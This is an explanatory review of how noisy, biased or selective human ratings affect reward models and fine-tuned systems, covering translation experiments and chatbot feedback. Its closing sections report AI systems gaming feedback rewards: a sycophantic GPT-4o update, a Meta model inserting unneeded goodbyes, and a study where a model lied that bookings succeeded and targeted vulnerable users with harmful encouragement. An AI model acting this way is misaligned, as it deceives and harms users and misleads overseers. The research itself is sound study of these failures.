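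A line fitted to a handful of ratings mostly follows their noise. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, therefore moves each person's estimates towards the average rater's:

b(shrunk) = ω b(own) + (1 − ω) b(average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true offsets across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated offset, which falls as they rate more outputs. The same formula applies to slopes.

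Raj estimates that rater offsets in PRISM have a standard deviation of about 11 points out of 100, and that the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. If a rater seems 20 points more lenient than average after six ratings, ω is 0.56 and the method assumes an offset of 11 points. If the 20-point difference persists over 20 ratings, ω is 0.81 and the assumed offset rises to 16 points.

### PEBS on two datasets

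PRISM is a demanding test because participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversies, and had no guidelines on what made a response good. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* acknowledges that numerical scores add noise to each person's ratings and are harder to compare between people than rankings.

Raj used 1,394 participants with at least six ratings each, fitting the lines on four-fifths of each person's ratings and predicting the rest.

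| Calibration | Root-mean-square error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line per person | 23.73 |
| A separate line per person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage lowered the prediction error by 8.58% compared with using one line for all raters. Correcting only each rater's offset lowered it by 7.46%, so most of the gain came from knowing how high each person usually scores. The remaining error is over 23 points. Raters do differ in leniency and spread, but these differences explain only a small part of why PRISM ratings are hard to predict.

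The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. In the same test, another method that groups similar users reached 8.13%. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants, and it needs about five ratings from a person before it beats the shared line.

If the slope is positive, the correction cannot change which of two outputs a person is predicted to prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without it. But the correction changes the gaps between rewards, which matter for fine-tuning with a KL penalty. In one PPO test, training collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1 with the uncorrected reward, but did not collapse with the corrected one.

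The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Two examples fixed the ends of the scale: a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100. Because everyone rated the same requests, differences between their average ratings cannot come from seeing different material. PEBS reduced the error on this dataset by 9.66%.

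These datasets have fine-grained scales. On MultiPref, where people compared responses on a five-point scale, Raj's theory predicted an 18% gain but the actual gain was 0.5%, so the PRISM result may not carry over to star ratings. The method also requires knowing who gave each rating, and HelpSteer2's public data, for example, does not identify its annotators.

### Scores from raters with unknown scales

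An offset and a slope cannot describe every rater. A rater might, for example, be harsh about poor outputs and generous about good ones. Wang and Shah assume only that each rater gives higher scores to better outputs. Many researchers believed that, under this assumption, only each rater's ranking of the outputs is informative. If so, choosing the better output would be guesswork when each rater scores just one, because there would be no rankings.

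Wang and Shah prove that it is possible to do better than guessing if raters get their outputs at random. Their rule picks the higher-scoring output with probability

(1 + w) / 2

where w rises with the gap between the two scores, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). With the lenient and strict raters from before, there are two equally likely assignments:

| Assignment | A's score | B's score | Chance of picking B |
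|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater sees A | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Lenient rater sees B | 2.5 | 4.5 | 83% |

The rule picks B, the better output, 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for always picking the higher score. The lenient rater's output gets the higher score under both assignments, but by a larger margin when it is better, so the size of the gap helps identify the better output. Wang and Shah also show that no rule without randomness can guarantee an advantage over guessing for all possible scales.

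The advantage over rankings can be tiny. Wang and Shah intended the result for careful evaluations such as peer review, whereas in quick online tasks a person's scores may not even match their own ranking. The theorem disproves the claim that uncalibrated scores contain no information beyond rankings, but a developer who can estimate people's offsets will usually learn much more.

### Asking the same person twice

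The most direct way to measure random noise is to have people rate the same output more than once. Training datasets rarely include such repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for accidental ones (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same participant. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

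In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompts and responses were identical, and the ratings differed by 35 points on average. That average is higher than the typical difference between repeat ratings because it excludes gaps below 15 points. The figures for the full set are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report a mean difference of 23.7 points for all 683 pairs, which would require the 136 inconsistent pairs to differ by at least 58 points on average. Some of the inconsistency may come from context, since PRISM's participants saw other responses alongside the one they were rating.

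PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but it includes differently worded requests with the same meaning. The same person's ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these ratings do not reflect a settled preference. A person may have no opinion about a routine greeting but still has to move the slider. Someone may also find a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. One participant rated such an answer 87 and then 54. Averaging reduces the variation in both cases, but the average provides information about what the person values only in the second case.

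#### Harm labels that flip

Removing inconsistent raters can change the conclusion. In PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

Inconsistency in this dataset is therefore not just symmetrical noise around a shared average. But this doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may favour strict ones whether or not they judge more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

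### Order, fatigue and state of mind

A rating can also depend on what the person has just seen. Mathur and colleagues analysed 12 sets of 100 translations, each scored by at least 15 people on a 100-point slider. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging over 15 people reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. If each person sees them in a separate random order, the bias varies between people and averages out.

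The effect was about three times as strong in the first third of a set as in the last, perhaps because people were still settling on a scale. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items in varying orders. Scores for different items were closer together at the start, possibly because workers were saving the ends of the scale for more extreme items. Early ratings may therefore understate differences in quality, and practice ratings could help.

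The previous item can also push a score in the opposite direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several very subjective ones. A developer cannot correct for such effects by shifting every score by the same amount.

Labels can shift gradually as raters work through a batch. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels that 908 people gave to batches of 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Fatigue is a possible cause, but the study could not separate it from other explanations. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that asking about hate and offensiveness on separate screens changed the rates by five to seven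 points. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that such design choices also affect the models trained on the labels.

Raters' frame of mind can also affect their scores. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment with 104 participants in which prompting people to draw on their own experience raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5. The prompt may have helped them notice real harms they would otherwise have missed, or it may have made them overly sensitive.

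Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may systematically change what raters reward. For example, distressed raters might favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure any such effect.

If most raters are under the same strain, their average rating shifts, and collecting more ratings only makes the shifted average more precise. Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 raters provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

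### Disagreement as error or information

HelpSteer2's developers dropped prompts where the helpfulness scores for a response were too far apart, treating large disagreements mostly as error. Li and colleagues, by contrast, chose many borderline requests for PluriHarms because they see disagreement as evidence that people have different values.

They found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. These patterns suggest that some disagreement is systematic, but they are weak. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, compared with 27.3% for features of the requests. Raj similarly found that gender was the only one of six demographic characteristics in PRISM clearly related to leniency, and it explained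 less than 2% of the variation. A person's group is therefore a poor substitute for their own ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues used the same PluriHarms ratings to argue that some apparent disagreement does not reflect values. Repeat ratings can help separate this kind of disagreement from the kind that does. Suppose two people each rate an answer twice. If one gives 2 and 2 and the other gives 5 and 5, they have a stable disagreement. If one gives 2 and 5 and the other gives 5 and 2, their ratings show no stable disagreement. The average is 3.5 in both cases, so they look the same in a dataset that stores only averages.

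However, consistent ratings do not prove that raters who disagree have different values. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, and clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

Calibration can also remove real differences of opinion. A person who rates every request as 10 points more harmful than others do may use the slider differently, or may believe that AI systems should be more cautious. The scores look the same either way, but subtracting the 10 points is right only in the first case. In the second, it removes the person's opinion.

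### What one average does to a minority

Even perfectly accurate ratings cause a problem when groups of users want different things, for example if 70% prefer a blunt answer and 30% prefer a gentle one.

| | Blunt answer | Gentle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's rating | 5 | 3 |
| Minority's rating | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.3 |

If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a model trained on the average rating gives the blunt answer 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives the blunt answer 99% of the time, so the minority almost always gets an answer it rates 1. A model trained only on the minority's ratings, with β at 1, would give the gentle answer 95% of the time. Collecting more ratings from the same population does not change this outcome.

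In one analysis of real ratings from PRISM, random groups of US participants chose a chatbot for everyone by average rating. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100, but those choices left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular chatbot had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four.

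*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses two alternatives to a single average, which are learning a separate reward for each person, as PReF does, or one for each cluster of similar people. Smaller groups represent their members' tastes better but provide less data, so their rewards are noisier. Shrinkage involves a similar trade-off, because it helps most people who have given few ratings but pulls the estimate for someone with unusual standards towards the majority.

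If everyone must share one model, the developer can combine people's rewards by a rule other than the average. A rule that protects the worst-off group would choose the gentle answer, because its lowest rating from either group is 3 rather than 1. Calibration matters more under this rule, which treats a 3 from one group as equal to a 3 from the other.

Raters may also exaggerate if they know their scores will be combined. If the minority raised its rating of the gentle answer from 4 to 5, the gap between the averages would shrink from 0.5 to 0.2. For raters who report probabilities instead of stars, Park and colleagues design a system of costs under which each person does best by reporting honestly.

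## Noisy ratings in machine translation experiments

In 2017 and 2018, machine translation researchers studied how much noise in ratings harms a model trained on them, a question that studies of rater consistency often leave out. Their systems were small recurrent networks that could only translate, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to today's language models.

Translation suits such experiments because a program can score the outputs. The usual metric, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human reference translation. Researchers can use BLEU both as a noise-free substitute for human ratings and as a test of the trained system.

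### Simulated raters

Nguyen and colleagues treated each translation's BLEU score as its true quality and distorted the score before the learner saw it. They used three functions of the true score s:

- *Coarseness* rounds the score to round(gs)/g, with s between 0 and 1. With g = 5 there are six possible scores, and 0.34 becomes 0.4. With g = 1 only 0 and 1 remain, as with thumbs up and thumbs down.
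- *Variance* replaces the score with a draw from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λσ(s)².
- *Skew* replaces the score with s^ρ. A harsh rater has ρ above 1, so with ρ = 2 a score of 0.3 becomes 0.09. A generous rater has ρ below 1, so with ρ = 0.5 the same score becomes 0.55.

The researchers estimated σ(s) from 7,200 translations, each scored by several crowd workers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is about 0.64s when the average score s is below 50 and 67 − 0.67s when it is above. The standard deviation is therefore about 33 points for a translation with an average score near 50, but only 6 or 7 for one with an average of 10 or 90. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the variance of the human ratings.

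They first trained German-English and Chinese-English systems on nearly 190,000 translated sentences each. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences once each and received one score per translation. With undistorted scores, the average BLEU of these translations rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese.

| Distortion | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Six or more possible scores | None |
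| Only two possible scores | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| 20% of human variance | None |
| 100% of human variance | About 30% smaller |
| Most levels of skew | At most 10% smaller |
| Very harsh raters (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller |

Variance did the most harm overall. Averaging five independent ratings of each translation would reduce the variance to a fifth of its original level, which these systems tolerated. With a fixed budget, however, this would mean rating a fifth as many translations, and the experiment did not compare it with rating more translations once each.

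Skew keeps the scores in order, so it did little harm except when it made the differences among ordinary translations too small to learn from. With ρ = 4, scores of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.002 and 0.008. The harm was greatest for Chinese, where the translations had lower scores to begin with.

But each run used a single value of ρ, as if all the raters were equally harsh. Nguyen and colleagues note that real raters tend to be either harsh or encouraging. A translation with a true score of 0.4 would get 0.16 from a rater with ρ = 2 and 0.63 from one with ρ = 0.5. If the learner's data did not identify the rater behind each score, this difference would act as variance, the more damaging kind of distortion.

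The simulated noise was also independent across translations, unlike the repeated errors of real raters. The systems had already seen over 95% of the rated sentences during their initial training, so the main measure mostly captures how much they improved on familiar sentences, although BLEU on new sentences followed a similar pattern.

Noise can matter much less when the learner has fewer options. Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, simulated users with the same kinds of distortion, but their learner only had to choose among eight finished translation systems. Coarse or variable scores made almost no difference. Skew lowered BLEU by about two to four points for two of the three learning methods and slightly raised it for the third. With eight options, a learner can collect hundreds of ratings of each, and the random errors average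 out. A system that learns to write translations usually gets only one rating of any given sentence.

### Star ratings from eBay users

Kreutzer and colleagues used ratings that eBay users had given to Spanish translations of English product titles. Half of the titles averaged five stars, and only 34% had more than one rating.

As a check on the users' ratings, three bilingual annotators also rated 1,000 of the translations. Their average scores had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the users' ratings, which means essentially no relationship. For example, one user gave 1 star to a translated title about bean seeds that the annotators rated 4.66 on average.

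The annotators did not agree well with each other either. Their Fleiss's kappa, another measure that is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.12. It treats 4 versus 5 stars as being as serious a disagreement as 1 versus 5, so it makes star ratings look less consistent than Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores would. Three other annotators only had to say whether they agreed with a user's rating. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, tending to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

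The researchers attribute this result to the ratings' low reliability and probably low validity, meaning that the ratings may not have measured translation quality at all. Users had no instructions on what each number of stars meant. They might have been reacting to the product, its picture or the transaction, and some might have deliberately given misleading ratings. The product titles were also hard to judge, since most were strings of keywords.

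#### Real ratings and shuffled ratings

The researchers trained a translation system on the logged ratings, using the objectives described earlier for learning from logs. They then randomly reassigned the ratings to different translations and trained again. As a further check, they replaced the ratings with BLEU scores.

| Rewards | BLEU after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.38 |
| User ratings | 28.19 |
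| User ratings, shuffled | 28.19 |
| User ratings and a reward model | 28.41 |
| BLEU scores | 30.19 |
| BLEU scores, shuffled | 28.20 |
| BLEU scores and a reward model | 31.11 |

Real ratings were no more useful than shuffled ones. The algorithms could learn from clean BLEU scores, so the problem was mainly the ratings. The comparison favours BLEU scores because BLEU was also the final test, so ratings that measured some other real quality could look like noise. But the users' ratings did not match the bilingual annotators' judgements either, which makes that explanation less likely.

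On held-out titles, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.88 when it learned from BLEU scores. It also gave high scores to translations with serious errors. Training against it raised the predicted reward by 1.49 points without improving BLEU. The translations also became clearly worse as measured by translation error rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference.

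The researchers then trained the system to imitate the logged translations, which raised BLEU to 34.47. Using only the translations with five stars gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, but these differences were not statistically significant. Training on translations of product titles improved the system whether or not users had liked them.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with search data. They recorded which translated titles people clicked on and rewarded the system for using words from the person's search. A measure of how well the titles matched the searches rose to 68, from 63 when the system imitated the clicked titles without the reward. BLEU hardly changed, rising from 34.39 to 34.52. A search shows which words the person wanted, so it is more specific than a star rating, though it covers only one aspect of a good translation.

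### A controlled rating study

The eBay results suggested that more reliable ratings might work. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested this in a laboratory study. They measured rater agreement, trained reward models on the judgements, and used those models to train a translation system.

The experiment used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each translated by two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to TED talks. The sentences were chosen so that their two translations had similar lengths but clearly different scores on an automatic quality metric. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others compared the two translations of each sentence and could also choose "no preference". Neither group saw a reference translation.

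To measure self-agreement, the researchers repeated 200 of the translations in the rating task and 100 of the pairs in the comparison task. They divided each task into five sections and never repeated an item within a section.

| Judgements | Inter-rater alpha | Mean intra-rater alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, normalised per rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Normalised ratings, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
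| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Ratings and comparisons had about the same inter-rater agreement, and normalising each person's ratings helped a little. People agreed with themselves more often when making comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). With 16 people in one group and 14 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

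*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence) later cites only the filtered values of 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that people rate more reliably than they compare. That conclusion is too strong, because the filter kept half of the raters in one task and about a third in the other, with different cut-offs for self-agreement. Among all participants, the values were 0.28 and 0.24.

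Some translations were harder to rate than others. One system translated only the first of two German sentences, giving "Find out how you would survive." This was among the translations people disagreed about most, presumably because the English was fluent but half the content was missing. Participants said the hardest part of rating was weighing different kinds of error. When comparing translations, they found it hardest to choose between ones that were similar or equally bad.

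In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, Kreutzer (2020) estimated how much the preference for one system over the other varied between sentences and between raters. The variance was 0.038 between sentences and 0.002 between raters, so which system people preferred depended much more on the sentence than on who was judging.

#### From agreement to a trained system

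Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained one reward model on the averaged, normalised ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. They measured the correlation between each reward model's scores and the TER of 1,314 new translations. A more negative correlation is better, because a high TER means many errors. They then trained a general-purpose translation system against each reward model and measured its BLEU on TED talks.

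| Reward model's training data | Correlation with TER | BLEU of trained system |
|---|---|---|
| None (system before fine-tuning) | n/a | 27.0 |
| Ratings by 16 people | −0.219 | 28.1 |
| Ratings by the 8 most consistent | −0.234 | 28.1 |
| Comparisons by 14 people | −0.131 | 27.8 |
| Comparisons by the 5 most consistent | −0.126 | not reported |
| BLEU scores | −0.257 | 28.2 |
| Comparisons based on BLEU scores | −0.131 | 27.8 |

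Training on the ratings improved the system by 1.1 points, and training on the comparisons improved it by 0.8. Both gains were statistically significant, and two other automatic metrics also improved. Training on the ratings worked almost as well as training on BLEU scores for the same translations, even though the best of these correlations is weak.

Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, reached only 27.5. Replacing the ratings with BLEU scores for the same translations also gave 27.5, so the number of translations limited the result in that case, not noise in the ratings. Training with unlimited BLEU scores for new translations raised the result to 32.5.

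The researchers conclude that reliable judgements lead to better reward models, which in turn lead to better translation systems, but their results support only part of this. Removing the less consistent raters nearly doubled inter-rater alpha, from 0.28 to 0.51, but hardly changed the reward model and did not change the final BLEU score.

Averaging probably explains why. The reliability of an average over n raters is roughly nα/(1 + (n − 1)α), where α is their agreement. If everyone rated every translation, this gives 0.86 for all 16 raters and 0.89 for the best eight. The selected raters were individually more reliable, but there were fewer of them to average. For comparisons, the formula gives 0.81 for all 14 people and 0.76 for the best five, so filtering may even have made the averaged judgements less reliable. On eBay, most titles had a single rating, so averaging could not reduce the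 noise in the same way.

Rater agreement does not explain the advantage of ratings over comparisons either. BLEU scores contain no noise from human raters, yet turning them into comparisons weakened the reward model by about as much. The researchers converted each pair of scores into a probability of preferring one translation, and this probability was close to 50% for most realistic score differences. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.3 became a 55% preference for the higher-scoring translation. This conversion may have discarded much of the information about quality.

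#### How much the human ratings contributed

With only 800 rated translations, the reward models could easily have memorised their training data. The researchers therefore added 90,000 translations of other text with BLEU scores, and drew 80% of the training batches from them. Kreutzer's thesis explains that this also kept the reward model consistent with BLEU, the metric used in the final test. Poor agreement with BLEU had been a problem with the eBay ratings.

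The human ratings were therefore a small part of the reward model's training data. The 2018 paper does not report a system trained with the additional BLEU scores alone, so those scores may account for some of the 1.1-point gain. This could also explain why human ratings, filtered ratings and BLEU scores led to nearly the same result.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers repeated the final training three times with different random seeds and the results varied little, but this does not show how much they would vary with other students or sentences. The researchers also did not have people judge the final translations. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes an earlier system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up in human evaluation.

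### Whether the rewards matter at all

A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning might improve translations regardless of the rewards. Choshen and colleagues found in 2020 that giving every translation a reward of 1 improved BLEU about as much as giving better translations higher rewards. They suspected that training mainly made the system's most likely words even more likely.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, compared BLEU scores with a constant value as rewards. When they continued training on the kind of text a system had already been trained on, no method gained much, so a constant reward could look competitive. They then adapted a system trained on general text to TED talks, where it started at 20.35 BLEU. A constant reward left that score unchanged. Informative rewards for one translation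 per sentence raised it to 22.62, or 24.53 when they subtracted the average reward. With five translations per sentence, it reached 27.08.

The rewards therefore matter when the system has something new to learn. The laboratory study also adapted a general system to TED talks, a setting where rewards can help. Nguyen and colleagues stayed within one kind of text and did not test a constant reward. But their gains shrank as the scores became noisier, which would be hard to explain if the system were not learning from the scores.

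### Similar tests with language models

Researchers have repeated parts of this work with larger language models. Ahmadian and colleagues and Viano and colleagues tested noise much as Nguyen and colleagues did, by adding random errors to scores that did not come from people.

Slator's *Use Quality Metrics to Improve Machine Translation* describes a 2023 paper by Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues that used automatic quality metrics as reward models for language models. This avoids the inconsistency of individual raters during training, but any systematic errors in the metric remain.

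The studies of human ratings by HelpSteer2's developers, Ghafouri and colleagues, and Raj each cover only part of the process from rating to trained model. None of them compared policies trained on ratings from all raters with policies trained on ratings from only the consistent raters. The translation study made that comparison and got 28.1 in both cases.

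## Ratings from users of deployed chatbots

Nobody has trained chatbot users to rate responses or told them what to look for. The same was true of the eBay shoppers whose star ratings failed to improve a translation system. Companies still want chatbot users' ratings because these are the people the product is meant to serve.

### From a reaction to a reward

A developer can turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward by training a classifier to predict the probability that a new output will get a thumbs up. The developer can instead fine-tune the generative model directly on the labels with KTO.

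Some systems learn only from positive reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes one for Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. The developers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, so an answer that a user liked but didn't react to got the same label as one the user disliked. Knox and Stone avoided this in their Tetris experiment by treating silence as no feedback.

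Unlike paid raters, who follow guidelines and score every output in a batch, users decide when to react and usually judge how an answer feels. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to close a conversation. Answers that seemed correct also attracted Love reactions, but someone who asks a question often can't tell whether the answer is right. The classifier trained on these reactions was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

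### How selective response biases the average

Suppose an answer pleases 600 of its 1,000 readers and displeases the other 400. If 2% of each group rate it, the developer sees 12 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down, which gives the correct approval rate of 60%. If 4% of the pleased readers rate it instead, there are 24 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down. Measured approval rises to 75%, although the answer is the same, and it would still be 75% with a million readers.

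In general, selective response multiplies the odds of a thumbs up:

observed odds = true odds × (response rate of pleased users / response rate of displeased users)

Here the true odds of 1.5 become 3. If the ratio of response rates is the same for every output to a prompt, the log-odds all shift by the same constant, so a reward based on log-odds would lead to the same KL-penalised policy. The bias does more damage when some kinds of answer attract more reactions than others.

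| | Dry, accurate answer | Warm, weaker answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased users out of 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Pleased users who respond | 1% | 4% |
| Displeased users who respond | 2% | 1% |
| Thumbs up and thumbs down | 8 and 4 | 24 and 4 |
| Observed approval | 67% | 86% |
| Thumbs up per 1,000 messages | 8 | 24 |

The weaker answer gets the higher approval rate. If a missing reaction counts as zero, as in Meta's system, the weaker answer gets three times the reward. A policy can then increase its reward by making users more likely to react, without pleasing more of them.

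### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

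OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it used to shape its models' behaviour.

In the second statement, OpenAI gave what it called an early assessment, presenting a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several contributors. The update had also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed without either the weights of the rewards or a version trained without that signal.

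Adding a reward can weaken an existing one. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points, but if the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it had some of the same bias as the new reward. Although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company later said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when such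 trials looked good.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta's study measured the effects of giving user reactions more weight. Han and colleagues chose the Love reaction partly because it was associated with people returning to the chatbot. When the share of messages with a Love reaction on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both react more and return more.

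The researchers trained the classifier on a million conversations, including 100,000 with a Love reaction. Given one message with a Love reaction and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when users tried those versions. None of the ten had been trained directly to earn Love reactions, so this result does not show how reliable the classifier remains once a model is trained to maximise its scores.

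The researchers then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on annotators' comparisons and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on predicted Love reactions varied. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the training objective included a KL penalty.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
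|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in the live test | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. Because reactions are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. This interval treats all prompts as independent, but Meta randomized by user, and one user can send many prompts. The true interval is probably wider, so the moderate version's gain could be due to chance, while the aggressive version's gain is much less likely to be.

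The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction, because people often react at the end of a conversation. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in every turn. It over-optimised a reward that depends on when people react as well as on what they like.

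The classifier also penalised justified refusals, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this. They describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, but the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. They suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high, which might limit goodbyes to where they fit.

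### Learning which users to please

User ratings also differ from paid raters' ratings in that the user's own messages are in the model's context, so the model can adapt its answer to that user's weaknesses. It usually has no information about a paid rater.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B through repeated rounds of KTO on feedback from other language models that simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

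In another task, users discussed personal problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice.

Such a small group matters because the policy can learn to respond differently to it, gaining its approval without losing that of other users. Suppose the 98% approve of sound advice, while the 2% approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and giving the 2% harmful encouragement instead raises it to 100%. A company that monitors average approval would see a small improvement.

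To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into the training examples. Even when it made up 75% of the examples, this data did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy task, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model then discouraged users from taking the trip instead of lying that bookings had succeeded, and this is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users in the therapy task were susceptible.

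The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and in most experiments they described those users to the model as gullible or dependent. The model still targeted them without that description. The study is strong evidence that training can teach a model to exploit such users if they exist, but it does not show how common they are.

### Approval of harmful conversations

Later evidence from real users suggests that the concern is realistic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to analyse more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. The classifier flagged three kinds of conversation: those that could distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user left moral judgements to the AI, and those in which the user left important personal decisions to it. All three kinds had higher thumbs-up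 rates than the average conversation.

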